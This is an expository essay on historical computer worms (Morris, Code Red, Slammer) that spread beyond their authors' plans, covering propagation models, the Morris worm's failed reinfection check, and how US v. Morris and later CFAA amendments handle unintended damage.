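# Computer worms that spread further than their authors intended, and what criminal law can deter

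## How worms spread and how punishment is supposed to deter

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network. The Morris worm of November 1988 was the first to disrupt the Internet, and later worms, including Slammer in 2003 and WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017, interrupted work at banks, hospitals and shipping companies. Several of the most damaging worms seem to have spread further, faster or earlier than their authors planned. Criminal law relies heavily on the threat of punishment, which can deter people by changing what they decide to do. If nobody chose the damage, it is unclear which decision the threat could have changed. Proposals to forbid AI systems from copying themselves face the same difficulty.

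*A Tour of the Worm*, Seeley's early dissection of the Morris worm, defines a virus as a fragment of code that inserts itself into other programs, and a worm as a program that travels and runs on its own. The payload is the part of a worm that does something other than spread, such as encrypting or erasing files. A worm can do serious harm without a payload. The glossary in *Code-Red Worms*, an analysis by the Center for Applied Internet Data Analysis (CAIDA), mentions damage to infected machines and, separately, the congestion that the copying itself causes.

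Release is the act that first lets a worm run on computers its author does not control. Before release, the author can rewrite or delete the program. Once copies are on other people's machines, the author often has no way to communicate with them. Orman (2003) notes in *The Morris Worm* that the worm's author could not trace its progress or control it. Any restraint therefore has to be written into the code before release. A limiter is a feature meant to restrict a worm's spread, such as a reinfection check, a copy counter or an expiry date.

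### Why reach is hard to predict

In July 2001 a worm called Code Red began infecting web servers that ran unpatched Microsoft software. Each copy generated random Internet addresses and tried to break into the machines it found there. In the first version, the random number generator started from the same value, or seed, on every machine, so every copy tried the same lists of addresses. Because the copies mostly reached machines that were already infected or not vulnerable, this version spread slowly and did little damage. On 19 July a variant appeared that shared almost all of the first version's code but used a different seed on each machine. It infected more than 359,000 machines in under fourteen hours, by CAIDA's count.

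Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted a simple model to that day. Let *a* be the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has already infected. Let *K* be the number of new machines that one infected machine finds and infects per hour at the start, when almost every target is still free. As *a* rises, a copy that picks addresses at random wastes more of its attempts, and its rate falls to *K*(1 − *a*). The share of infected machines then changes as

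da/dt = K a (1 − a)

While *a* is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the number of infected machines grows exponentially, in proportion to e^(Kt) with *t* in hours, because every new copy makes further copies. As *a* approaches 1, the targets run out and the curve flattens. A *K* of about 1.8 fit the traffic that one site, the Chemical Abstracts Service, recorded on 19 July reasonably well. The model is only a first approximation because it ignores patching, firewalls and differences between machines.

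Suppose an author starts a worm on one machine, that 360,000 machines are vulnerable, and that the author expects *K* to be 1.0. Solving the equation for that value and two slightly higher ones gives these numbers of infected machines.

| New infections per machine per hour (K) | After 4 hours | After 8 hours | After 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (the author's estimate) | 55 | 2,960 | 112,000 |
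| 1.2 | 121 | 14,200 | 300,000 |
| 1.5 | 403 | 112,000 | 358,000 |

An author who comes back after eight hours finds nearly five times as many infected machines as planned if the true rate is 1.2, and about thirty-eight times as many if it is 1.5. By the twelfth hour the gap has shrunk to roughly threefold, but only because the faster worms are running out of machines to infect.

*K* determines how quickly a worm spreads but doesn't affect the final size of the epidemic. Left alone, a slow worm and a fast one both infect every vulnerable machine, so an author who wants a small outbreak needs either a working limiter or a small number of vulnerable machines. The author also doesn't fully control *K*, because a random probe is more likely to succeed when more machines are vulnerable. When Code Red resumed spreading on 1 August, its code was the same but *K* was only about 0.7 new infections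 per hour. Staniford and colleagues inferred that the number of vulnerable systems had fallen to a little under 40 percent of the July figure. Predicting the August rate would have required surveying other people's servers.

Even measurements made after the fact differed considerably. A rate of 1.8 per hour means that the infected population doubles about every 23 minutes. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), which Staniford and Weaver also co-wrote, gives Code Red's doubling time as 37 minutes, or about 1.1 per hour. Over ten hours, with unlimited targets, the two rates would produce totals that differ by a factor of more than 800.

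Code Red did have a limiter of sorts, a rule that stopped it from spreading on the 20th of each month. The rule took effect as written, at midnight Universal Time at the end of 19 July, but it prevented very little that day. The number of copies had already been level for a few hours, since the worm had infected most of the servers it was going to infect.

Slammer spread too fast for anyone to stop it in time, including an author who had second thoughts. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and the worm reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, according to the same team's online report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003). Each copy sent a single small packet to each target and did not wait for a reply, so an infected machine could attack as fast as its connection allowed. Growth slowed after about three minutes because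 the copies were competing for bandwidth, which the simple model leaves out. Many sites began to filter the traffic within an hour, long after the worm had infected almost every machine it could.

Some mistakes limit a worm's spread. The fixed seed held back the first Code Red, and Slammer's author made two errors in the random number generator that left each copy cycling through only part of the Internet's address space. Worms that stall attract little attention, so a collection of famous worms probably overstates how often authors' mistakes make a worm spread too far.

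### Four kinds of unintended spread

Unintended spread is copying that exceeds what the worm's author planned in reach, speed, load or timing. A worm can exceed the plan in one of these ways but not the others, so the cases are easier to understand when the four are considered separately.

The most obvious way a worm can exceed its author's intentions is in reach. It gets onto more machines than the author had in mind, or onto the wrong ones, as when a program built for one organisation's network turns up in another's. A worm can also spread faster than planned, infecting exactly the machines its author wanted but in an hour instead of a month.

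Load is the burden on each infected machine and on the network around it. Slammer had no malicious payload, yet Moore and colleagues observed probe rates of up to 26,000 per second, and the traffic saturated whole sites' connections and crashed network equipment. News reports at the time linked the worm to failures of emergency-call terminals in Bellevue, Washington, and of Bank of America cash machines. The Morris worm overloaded machines because one in seven new copies skipped the check meant to keep copies from piling up on the same computer.

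Timing covers copying outside the period the author planned, for instance when an unfinished version escapes from a test. Code Red is a minor example of copying that went on too long. It read the date from each infected machine's clock, so machines with wrong clocks kept spreading it after its stopping date.

A limiter usually restrains only one of these. Orman points out that the Morris worm's check dealt with repeated infection of the same machine but did not cap the total number of machines infected. Similarly, an expiry date does not limit the load while the worm is running. A limiter is evidence that the author wanted to hold something back, but weak evidence about the author's attitude to everything else the worm did.

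### What the law asks about the author's mind

Mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind", is the mental state, such as intention or recklessness, that a crime requires. US federal statutes don't define these states uniformly, and federal courts sometimes look to the Model Penal Code, an influential draft code from the American Law Institute, for guidance. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) illustrates the code's four levels with a glass at a crowded rooftop restaurant. A patron who throws the glass at somebody below, hoping to hit them, acts purposely. One who drops it into a crowd, practically certain that it will hit someone but not aiming to hit anyone, acts knowingly.

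The two lower levels, recklessness and negligence, matter more for worms. A person is reckless if they go ahead while aware of a substantial and unjustified risk, as when a patron sets the glass on the ledge, realising that someone may well knock it onto the people below. A person is negligent if they fail to notice or guard against a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed, as when a patron sets the glass on the same ledge and never thinks about it falling. The injury may be identical, but the two differ in whether the patron was aware of the risk, which is often the fact in dispute when a worm spreads further than its author intended.

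Strict liability is liability for a result without proof of any mental state about that result. In *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gives the example of a statute against selling adulterated milk, under which a seller who took every proper care is still guilty. Hart describes most strict liability offences as petty and carrying fines. The Congressional Research Service associates strict liability in US federal law with things like explosives and toxic substances, which are so evidently dangerous that people should know the law probably regulates them.

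Offences also differ in whether the act must cause a particular harm. A conduct offence is complete once the forbidden act is done, so a witness who lies under oath commits perjury even if nobody believes the lie. A result offence is complete only if the harm occurs. *Actus reus in criminal law*, a page for law students, gives the example of throwing a stone, which is not in itself a crime but can become one if the stone hits a person or breaks a window. Another report from the same research service, *Components of Federal Criminal Law* (2024), lists a provision of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking, as a result offence because it applies where certain actions cause damage to a computer. For such an offence, it matters a great deal whether the required mental state attaches to the act, the damage, or both, because a worm's author may have intended the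 break-in but not the damage.

### What "unintended" can mean

In the eighteenth century, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham observed in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* that a person can intend an act without intending its consequences. He also described a middle case, the "obliquely" intentional consequence, which the person foresaw as likely but which was no part of their reason for acting. His example is the death of King William II of England, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot during a stag hunt. If Tyrrel aimed at the stag and never thought of hitting the king, or believed there was no danger of it, the killing was unintentional. If he aimed at the stag but saw that the arrow was as likely to kill the king, and shot anyway, he intended the death obliquely.

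Worm authors can exploit the ambiguity of the word "unintended". One may never have considered that the program could leave a particular network. Another may have considered it and trusted a limiter that failed. A third may have expected widespread damage and not cared, and a fourth may have wanted the worm everywhere and regretted only that it was conspicuous. Each might later call what happened unintended, because a less culpable state of mind can mean a lighter sentence or no crime at all.

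Outsiders have trouble checking such claims. Hart notes that the law depends more on the accused's own statements as it moves from questions of muscular control to what a person knew or foresaw, and then to self-control. Courts can instead ask what a reasonable person would have foreseen, which is easier to prove but may differ from what the accused foresaw. Program code helps somewhat, but it is ambiguous too. Seeley found features of the Morris worm that supported the story of an experiment gone wrong and others that contradicted it. Nobody came forward as Slammer's author, so it remains unknown whether the overload was accidental or intended.

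### The decision a threat acts on

The basic model of deterrence treats a potential offender as someone who weighs the gain from an act against the perceived chance and severity of punishment. If *G* is the gain, *p* is the perceived chance of punishment, and *S* is how bad the punishment would be, the person refrains when *p* × *S* is greater than *G*. A penalty can deter only people who anticipate it; Bentham writes of a man deterred "by the apprehension of the punishment".

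Bentham also listed the circumstances in which a threat must fail. The person may not know of the law. He may be an infant, or drunk, and so not influenced by distant penalties, or he may face some other evil at least as great as the one the law threatens. Another case on the list closely fits the runaway worm. A person knows what act he is about to perform but, because he is ignorant of the circumstances, does not know that it tends to produce the harm for which the law punishes it. He might well have obeyed the threat had he seen that it applied to him. In terms of the model, he leaves the punishment for the harm out of his calculation, so increasing *S* does not affect his decision.

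Hart thought this proved less than Bentham supposed. *Hart's Combined Theory* (2019), a set of lecture notes from Pomona College, gives his reply that a threat cannot deter an accident, but actually punishing people for accidents might make others more careful, because they would know that no excuse would be accepted. Hart also argued that the case for excuses must rest on fairness. For deterrence, though, his reply shifts attention to the time before the accident, when people could still take care.

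A worm's author has several such moments. The author decides to write a program that copies itself, where to test it, what limiter to give it, how far to trust that limiter, and usually to release it. If causing the harm was not one of the options the author weighed, which of these decisions can the threat of punishment influence?

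## The Morris worm of 1988: a reinfection check that failed

Robert Tappan Morris made all of those decisions within a few weeks. In the autumn of 1988 he was a first-year doctoral student in computer science at Cornell University, and his father was chief scientist of the US government's National Computer Security Center. He began writing the worm in October. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit judgment that upheld his conviction, he wanted to show how poor network security was by exploiting flaws he had discovered. He meant the worm to spread widely without attracting attention and to use too little computing time to disrupt anyone's work.

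The worm got into machines by exploiting bugs in a mail program and in a program that gave out information about users. It also guessed weak passwords and used arrangements that let users of one computer log in to another without a password. It could infect only Sun 3 and VAX computers running the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system.

The worm had no payload, but much of its code served to hide it. It ran under the name of an ordinary command interpreter, deleted its files once it had loaded them into memory, and replaced its running process with a fresh one about every three minutes. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), whose group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) took the program apart, report in *With Microscope and Tweezers* that it was written to spend much of its time idle, apparently to keep its processor use too low for anyone to notice.

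### The night of 2 November

Cornell's mail logs show someone testing the attack on the mail program from 19 October. The tests increased on 29 October, but they used a method of sending the worm that could not have worked. The logs first show a working method on 2 November, the day of the release.

The sources disagree about when the worm was released. The logs show a launch at Cornell just after 5 p.m. Eastern time, which may have been a last test. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, puts the infection of a public-access machine at MIT at about 6 p.m. and thinks this may have been the real start. Meredith (1989), in *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm*, reports that a university inquiry settled on a time shortly after 7:26 p.m. The court found that Morris released the worm from MIT to hide that it came from Cornell.

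By about 9 p.m. the worm had reached Stanford, and by midnight it was at Berkeley, Princeton, Maryland and Utah. Seeley, who worked at the University of Utah, recorded its effect on the computer science department's main machine. The load average, which is roughly the number of jobs waiting to run, was normally between 0.5 and 2 at that time of night. It reached 5 about half an hour after the infection and 16 after 72 minutes. Five minutes later the machine hit its limit of 100 processes and became unusable. A staff member killed every copy of the worm, but within about twenty minutes new infections had pushed the load to 27. He then shut the machine down, but half an hour later the load was 37.

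The worm overloaded machines at other sites too. Princeton's main machine crashed at a load of 68. At Purdue, Spafford's machines were so overloaded that he couldn't read his mail, which included a warning about the worm. He suspected a hardware fault and asked for a restart. The worm destroyed no files, but according to Seeley it caused running programs to fail, made some projects miss their deadlines and kept systems staff working around the clock. Managers at one institution were so frightened that they erased every disk that had been online.

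Groups at Berkeley and MIT published fixes over the next two days. Reynolds (1989), in *The Helminthiasis of the Internet*, reports that staff had cleared most computers within 48 to 72 hours. Network monitors recorded infection attempts until early December, so a few copies had survived.

### Two accounts of the one-in-seven rule

Morris knew that several copies of the worm on one machine would slow and eventually crash it, and would make the worm easier to detect. He therefore had the worm check each computer for an existing copy. But administrators could have defeated a simple check by programming their computers to answer "yes" falsely. To get round this, the Second Circuit explains, Morris had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it received a "yes". He also relied on shutdowns, which killed the worm and typically happened every week or two, to remove surplus copies before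 many could build up.

The researchers who decompiled the worm into readable source code give a different account. A new copy was already running, and had tried to infect at least one other machine, before the check began. It then drew a random number that gave it a one-in-seven chance of permanently skipping the check. Spafford (1989), in *The Internet Worm*, calls the copies that skipped it immortal. The other copies tried to contact an older copy on the same machine. If one replied, the two exchanged identifying numbers, then drew random numbers to decide which would exit.

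The copy that lost the draw finished its current round of work before exiting, and it could not exit until it had tried more than ten words from a built-in list as passwords. Seeley calculated that a new copy that lost would still run for more than fifteen minutes and attack at least eight other machines.

| | The appeal court | The decompiled code |
|---|---|---|
| When the check takes place | Before the worm copies itself onto the machine | After the new copy has started and has attacked at least one other machine |
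| What "one in seven" applies to | Every seventh "yes" | Each new copy, whatever answer it would have received |
| What happens in the other cases | No second copy | One of the two copies loses a random draw and exits later |

The worm's code supports the researchers' account. Their analyses were not fully independent, because the MIT and Berkeley groups exchanged code, but they agree on the one-in-seven chance and the delayed exit. Eichin and Rochlis also ran the checking routines in a test set-up and confirmed that they allowed multiple infections. The court's version may describe what Morris had planned, or simplify it for readers who were not programmers. The court seems right about his motive. Two years before the judgment, Spafford guessed that the immortal copies were meant to defeat a fake worm that would kill the real ones.

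The difference affects how much harm the worm did when the check worked. In the court's version, six out of seven visits to an infected machine used almost none of its resources. In the actual code, every successful visit started another copy, which used the machine's resources and attacked other computers even if it was due to exit.

The check also failed often. If several copies reached a clean machine within the same few seconds, none of them found an older copy to contact. One then answered later arrivals, while the others kept running and never checked again. The same thing could happen when a slow machine exceeded the time limits for exchanging numbers, so the check was least reliable on machines that were already overloaded.

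### How many copies the rule allowed

Even the court's simpler rule depended on how often other copies would contact an infected machine. Between one restart and the next, roughly

extra copies = contacts per day × days between restarts ÷ 7

If a machine receives one contact a day and restarts every ten days, it gains about 1.4 extra copies between restarts, which its users might not notice. At 100 contacts a day, it gains about 143 over the same ten days. The machine at Utah had failed with 100 processes in total. To keep the gain at 1.4 copies at the higher rate, Morris would have needed a one-in-700 rule instead of one in seven.

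Some machines received far more than 100 contacts a day. Spafford reports that one in the University of Chicago's physics department logged over 225 infection attempts from Cornell between midnight and 7:30 a.m., or about 30 an hour. If every attempt had succeeded, the one-in-seven rule alone would have added around four permanent copies an hour. Restarting a machine does little good at that rate, and according to Seeley, restarted machines were overloaded again within minutes.

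Morris couldn't have looked up the contact rate in advance, because it depended on how many copies were running elsewhere. Eichin and Rochlis thought that a machine with several copies spread the worm faster, perhaps in proportion to the number of copies. New copies also started without their parents' lists of infected machines, so they kept attacking the machines their parents had come from. Every extra copy that slipped past the check raised the contact rate, which let more copies through.

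Spafford thought the immortal copies were likely the main cause of the overload, but the timing at Utah suggests they were only part of it. The machine there reached its limit 77 minutes after infection. Producing even fifty immortal copies in that time would have taken about 350 successful arrivals, or four to five a minute. Delayed exits and failed checks probably caused much of the early overload. If so, the common explanation that Morris merely chose the wrong ratio is too simple, because a better ratio would not have fixed the rest of the check.

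Morris's precaution against a false "yes" may also have been of little use. Eichin and Rochlis do not include a false "yes" in their list of defences that people proposed or tried during the outbreak. The closest was a patch that switched on the worm's own exit flag, which had almost no effect because the worm delayed its exit.

### The attempt to stop it

Morris soon discovered that the worm was copying itself much faster than he had expected. He telephoned Andy Sudduth, a friend at Harvard. At 3:34 a.m. on 3 November, Sudduth anonymously warned a mailing list for network specialists that there might be a virus loose on the Internet and gave three steps for stopping it.

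Thirteen minutes later the message reached a mail relay, where it was held up because the relay's operators had shut down the connection to keep the worm out. Eichin and Rochlis put the delay at 20 hours, but the time stamps they reproduce show nearly 47, which agrees with Seeley's "almost two days". By the time subscribers could read the warning, the MIT and Berkeley groups had decompiled the whole worm and published repairs.

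Deliberate disconnection seems to have caused more of the delay than the clogged network that the Second Circuit blames. Many sites cut off their mail as soon as they learned that the worm travelled through it. This left them without instructions, while the worm could still get in by other routes.

Prompt delivery of Sudduth's message would have helped. It identified the flaw in the user-information program, which nobody fighting the worm had yet found, as far as Eichin and Rochlis knew. A Berkeley researcher found the flaw at about 8 a.m., but his colleagues did not read his message about it for some twelve hours, and Berkeley did not post a repair until that night.

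The slow route was partly a choice. Telephones were working, and a warning sent from Berkeley an hour before Sudduth's had included a number to call. At 6:45 a.m. another researcher phoned the National Computer Security Center, where Morris's father worked. Sudduth later explained that he had posted anonymously because he did not want to answer questions about how he knew.

Even a prompt warning could only have helped administrators deal with their own machines. The worm had no kill switch, a condition that makes running copies stop, so Morris could not shut it down.

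### Where the damage figures came from

The best-known figure for the outbreak, 6,000 infected machines, comes from a guess made in a television interview. On the evening of 3 November, a Boston crew interviewed two members of MIT's computing staff. They said that the Internet had 60,000 computers, a number from a conference talk the month before, and estimated that the worm had infected 10 percent of MIT's 2,000. Their colleagues Eichin and Rochlis call the 10 percent "a pure guess". Some reporters explained that 10 percent of the whole Internet would be as many as 6,000 machines, while others wrote that the worm had hit at least 6,000. eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* (2001) still stated as fact that the worm had infected 10 percent of the Internet.

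Infection rates varied widely between sites. At the research institute SRI, staff shut down more than 120 machines in one centre and found between a third and a half of them infected. At the University of Pennsylvania, the worm made 210 attempts in twelve hours and found no susceptible machine. Spafford put the overall infection rate below 5 percent, which would mean fewer than 3,000 computers. Cornell's inquiry could not confirm the figure of 6,000 and said only that the total was "surely in the thousands".

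Estimates of the cost vary even more. The court reported that dealing with the worm cost each installation between $200 and more than $53,000. A computer security industry association put the total at about $96 million, which the Cornell inquiry dismissed as "grossly exaggerated" and "self-serving". That total would require about 1,800 installations each paying $53,000. The court's range is more useful, although it doesn't show how many installations were near either end.

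### What was accidental

People who called the worm an accident could mean that Morris never intended to release it, that he never intended it to spread so far, or that he never intended it to overload machines, and the evidence is different for each claim.

Reynolds reports that some people in the computing community believed the worm had escaped during a test. The program does look unfinished. Seeley found bugs that suggested hasty work. Eichin and Rochlis were surprised that the author had left meaningful names on the program's routines, and took this as some support for a premature release. The worm also had room to carry twenty files but used only three. Its working delivery method first appears in the logs on 2 November, so Morris had at most a few hours to watch the finished program run.

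Morris seems to have deliberately released an unfinished program that he had barely tested. Spafford points out that starting the worm required a complicated set of instructions, which somebody was unlikely to type by mistake. Morris also chose an MIT machine to hide his tracks, which suggests that he planned the release.

The worm was designed to reach many machines. It first attacked gateways, the machines that connect one network to another, and it carried versions of itself for both kinds of computer. The Cornell inquiry concluded that Morris probably intended it to spread widely. The inquiry's findings appear in full in the university newspaper's article, which comer (1989) posted online as *a nice summary of the Cornell report*.

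The case that the overload was an accident is much stronger. Morris had worked hard to conceal the worm, and overloading a machine gave it away. The inquiry found no evidence that he intended uncontrolled copying. Spafford, however, thought that Morris might have meant to clog the network, though he accepted that the lack of destructive code counted against a wish to destroy data. He added that comments in Morris's code, which the Cornell report had described, suggested "even more sinister possibilities", but he did not say what they were.

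Seeley also suggested that Morris may have made the check weak on purpose, accepting a higher load in exchange for faster spread and hoping to stay just below the level at which people would notice. This explains both the one-in-seven rule and the delayed exit without assuming that he wanted to crash anything. If so, he knowingly accepted some extra load but underestimated how much there would be.

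Morris has said little publicly about the worm. He declined to speak to the Cornell inquiry on his lawyer's advice, and The Harvard Crimson's *Cornell Report Reviews Morris Computer Virus* noted that the panel had to speculate about his reasons. PC Gamer's *Remembering the Morris Worm, the first internet felony* found no sign that he had discussed it publicly since his trial.

The inquiry accused Morris of "reckless disregard" for the probable consequences, but also suggested that he may have been too absorbed in his creation to think about its effects. In criminal law the first would be recklessness and the second closer to negligence. The reinfection check suggests that Morris did think about the risk. He foresaw that multiple copies could crash a machine, wrote a safeguard against them, and then weakened it so that the worm would be harder to kill. It is less certain that he realised how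 large the remaining risk was, and the jury did not have to decide this to convict him.

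## United States v. Morris: convicting an author who did not intend the damage

At his trial, Morris said that he had meant the worm as an experiment and that his programming mistake had let it run wild, according to the Associated Press report in the Roanoke Times (1990). Judge Howard Munson read one sentence of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) as requiring prosecutors to prove that Morris intended to get into other people's computers without permission, but not that he intended any harm. Morris's explanation was therefore no defence, and the jury did not have to decide what he had foreseen. The jury convicted him in January 1990, and he appealed.

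### How far "intentionally" reaches

Congress had added the provision, section 1030(a)(5)(A), in 1986. It applied to anyone who "intentionally accesses a Federal interest computer without authorization" and in doing so alters, damages or destroys information, or prevents people from using a computer they are entitled to use, if others lose $1,000 or more within a year as a result. A federal interest computer could be one belonging to the government or a bank, or any computer used in an offence involving machines in more than one state. According to Dierks (1993), in *Computer Network Abuse*, the district court put the worm's total damage at $150,000, well above the $1,000 threshold.

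The Government argued that "intentionally" applied only to the access. Morris argued that it also applied to the damage, so prosecutors had to prove he meant to stop people from using their computers. He conceded that he had violated a neighbouring subsection, (a)(3), which made it a misdemeanour to break into a government computer. Under (a)(5), a trespass that caused enough loss was a felony, with a maximum of five years in prison instead of one. On the Government's reading, damage that Morris did not intend could therefore raise his crime from a misdemeanour to a felony.

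The Government's simplest argument was that the comma after "authorization" separated the access from everything that followed. Munson had also thought the text clear. The Second Circuit, ruling in 1991, did not think a comma could settle the matter. In a case about food stamps, the Supreme Court had applied a mental state near the start of a sentence to later phrases as well. The judges therefore looked at how Congress had drafted and amended the Act.

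The judges found their main evidence in the 1984 version of the law, which punished anyone who "knowingly accesses" a computer without authorization and by doing so "knowingly uses, modifies, destroys, or discloses" information in it. In 1986 Congress put the more demanding word "intentionally" before the access and no such word before the damage. The judges inferred that Congress had deliberately dropped the requirement that the damage be done knowingly.

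A Senate committee report explained why Congress had replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally." The senators worried that "knowingly" might cover people who accidentally got into someone else's files, and they wanted prosecutors to focus on those who clearly intended to enter. The court concluded that Congress had included the mental requirement to separate deliberate intruders from accidental ones, which gave no reason to apply it to the damage as well.

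Morris relied on the committee reports too, and some passages favour him. The same Senate report described the new offence as "designed to penalize those who intentionally alter, damage, or destroy" other people's data. The House committee called it a "malicious damage" felony and said that it had included an "intentional" standard. The term "malicious damage" suggests that the offender must want to cause damage.

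The Government also pointed out that some subsections of the Act state a mental requirement twice, which suggested that Congress repeated it whenever it was meant to apply twice. Morris replied that the drafters had to state two requirements in those subsections because the mental state for the access differed from the one for the result. He argued that where a single mental state covered both, they could write it once. The court found this plausible for the other subsections, but in the 1984 version of Morris's own subsection, the drafters had written the same word, "knowingly", in both places.

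The court seems to have dismissed the committee passages too quickly as "isolated language". They come from both chambers and describe the subsection in dispute, while the argument from the missing word depends on the drafters having noticed what they left out. The court also did not discuss the rule of lenity, a long-standing principle that courts resolve serious doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The Government's reading is probably still the better one, because it explains why the wording changed and Morris's does not. But the question was close, and a felony conviction depended on it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

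### Whether Morris had permission

Morris also argued that he had permission to use the network. He could use computers at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, and from there he could send mail to other machines and look up information about their users. He said that he had at most exceeded his authorised access, which (a)(5) did not punish.

The judges answered that Morris had not used the mail program or the user-information program for anything like their intended purpose. He had exploited holes in both programs to get into other computers, rather than sending mail or looking up users. The password guessing was even harder to describe as permitted use. Munson had added that even if Morris only exceeded his permission when he put the worm on the first machine, he had designed it to spread to computers where he had no account.

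Morris also wanted the jury to be told that the offence covered only "outsiders", meaning people with no right to use any federal interest computer. The Senate report had used that word. The court replied that Congress surely did not mean to protect a State Department employee who damages computers at the Defense Department.

A 1994 student note in the Washington University Law Quarterly, *It's Virus Season Again, Has Your Computer Been Vaccinated*, calls this the most troublesome part of the opinion because it is so closely tied to the facts that it gives later courts little guidance. The note also argues that people who write malicious software do not personally access each infected machine. An author may put a program on one computer, and someone else may then unknowingly carry it to the next on a disk.

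That objection is much stronger for viruses than for worms. Morris's program broke into each new machine by itself, following instructions he had written, so nobody else's decision came between the release and the later break-ins. The court did not require proof that he had any particular computer in mind. An author who intends a worm to enter any machine it can find therefore gains little by saying that it entered more machines than expected.

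### Probation instead of prison

On 4 May 1990 Munson fined Morris $10,050 and put him on probation for three years, with 400 hours of community service. Morris also had to pay for his own supervision. The Associated Press reported that prosecutors had asked for the maximum of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. They pressed less hard in court, according to Computer Underground Digest's *Observation of Robert Morris Sentencing* (1990) by Lawrence Kestenbaum, a lawyer and fellow Cornell student who watched the hearing. He wrote that the prosecutor said very little, accepted that the judge might depart from the federal sentencing guidelines, and hoped for at least some time in jail.

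The guidelines classed Morris's crime as fraud and deceit. A report prepared for Judge Munson therefore put the sentence at just under two years, which Kestenbaum remembered as 21 months. Morris's lawyer, Thomas Guidoboni, argued that Morris had not deceived anyone for gain and that destruction of property, which carried lower sentences, was a closer match. After a five-minute recess, Munson announced that none of the guidelines applied to the case or was even analogous, which left him free to choose the sentence himself.

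The judge's known explanation is brief: "The characteristics of this case were not fraud and deceit." Business Insider's *How The 'Computer Wizard' Who Created The First Internet Virus Got Off* repeats the remark from The New York Times. The remark explains why he rejected the guideline, but not why he chose probation over a shorter prison term.

Others have offered explanations for the sentence. Mark Rasch, who had prosecuted Morris, argued at a forum recorded in the National Academies Press' *Electronic Vandalism* that Morris avoided prison because the damage was accidental. Kestenbaum thought it mattered more that Morris had no history of crime, violence or greed, and was very unlikely to do anything similar. On TUHS, a mailing list about the history of Unix, a participant recalled in 2017 that the Internet's engineering steering group had made a submission to the court about the sentence,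 but he did not know how much effect it had. Morris's lack of intent probably helped him, but the surviving accounts of the hearing do not quote Munson saying so.

At the same forum, the lawyer Michael Godwin objected that the Act treated a person who caused damage by accident like a terrorist who caused it deliberately. Rasch replied that judges could make the distinction at sentencing. Morris's case partly supports Rasch, because the judge set aside the guidelines and did not send him to prison. But Morris was still a convicted felon, and a judge who accepted the calculation in the report would have imprisoned him for nearly two years.

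### Sablan and the wrongful act

A second appeal court took the same view of the 1986 wording in a case that did not involve a worm. A bank in Guam had fired Bernadette Sablan for getting round its security procedures. Early one morning in August 1992 she left a bar, entered the closed bank through an unlocked loading dock, and logged in to its mainframe with an old password. She said she had only opened some files and logged off, while prosecutors said she had changed some and deleted others. On either account, several files were badly damaged.

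Sablan pleaded guilty on condition that she could appeal the question of intent. In *United States v. Sablan* (1996), the Ninth Circuit admitted that the Act's wording allowed either reading. It then adopted the Second Circuit's reasoning, which relied on the Act's legislative history.

Sablan also argued, on a point the Morris opinion had not addressed, that a crime with no mental requirement for the damage violated the constitutional guarantee of due process. She relied on a 1994 decision in which the Supreme Court presumed that a mental requirement applies to each element that makes otherwise innocent conduct criminal. The Ninth Circuit answered that breaking into a computer is not innocent conduct. The prosecution had to prove that Sablan intended to access the computer without authorization, so nobody could be convicted under the Act without some wrongful intent.

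This is the clearest justification either court gave for punishing unintended damage. Punishing her for it resembles strict liability, but unlike Hart's careful milk seller, Sablan had chosen to do something she was not entitled to do. The reasoning shows she deserved some punishment, but not how much of it should depend on damage she may not have foreseen. The damage also affected her sentence. The trial judge put the bank's loss at about $28,000, and under the sentencing guidelines a loss above $20,000 raised the seriousness of the offence by four levels.

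### How Congress graded the offence

By the time of the Sablan ruling, Congress had replaced the wording that both courts were interpreting. Rasch described an obvious gap in the 1986 version at the forum. Someone with permission to use a computer could deliberately destroy everything on it without committing the offence, because the access was authorised.

The 1994 amendments closed that gap by replacing the requirement of unauthorised access with a requirement to prove the defendant's mental state about the damage. According to the United States Sentencing Commission's *Adequacy of Federal Sentencing Guideline Penalties for Computer Fraud and Vandalism Offenses* (1996), the new version covered people who sent out a program or command intending to damage a system, or with "reckless disregard" for the possibility. Reckless damage was only a misdemeanour. A hacker who broke in and caused damage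 without intending it or consciously risking it no longer committed this offence. So for about two years, prosecutors could not have convicted a worm author under (a)(5) on the theory that had succeeded against Morris.

In October 1996 Congress combined the two approaches. Anyone who intentionally caused damage was guilty of a felony, with or without permission to use the computer. Anyone who caused damage unintentionally, whether recklessly or not, was again guilty only if they had intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation. The amendments also replaced "federal interest computer" with "protected computer", which now includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication. Later amendments changed the penalties but kept the three grades. The table summarises the current provisions, from govinfo's *Title 18*, and gives the longest prison term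 for a first offence.

| Subsection | What the person must do | Mental state about the damage | Maximum term |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly sends out a program, a command or other code or information, and by doing so "intentionally causes damage without authorization" to a protected computer | Intention | 10 years |
| (a)(5)(B) | "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and as a result "recklessly causes damage" | Recklessness | 5 years |
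| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally accesses a protected computer in the same way and as a result "causes damage and loss" | None | 1 year |

The ten-year and five-year terms apply only if the offence causes one of several listed harms; otherwise the limit is one year. The list includes losses of $5,000 within a year, physical injury and, since 2008, damage to ten or more computers. Almost any worm that spreads will damage ten computers. For an offence under (a)(5)(A), the maximum rises to 20 years if the offender knowingly or recklessly causes serious injury, and to life if the offender knowingly or recklessly causes a death.

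Congress has changed the law most on damage that the offender neither intended nor recklessly risked. Causing such damage as an intruder could be a five-year felony in 1986, was no offence under (a)(5) in 1994, and has been a misdemeanour for first offenders since 1996. Godwin's objection is much weaker now that the Act separates careless intruders from malicious ones.

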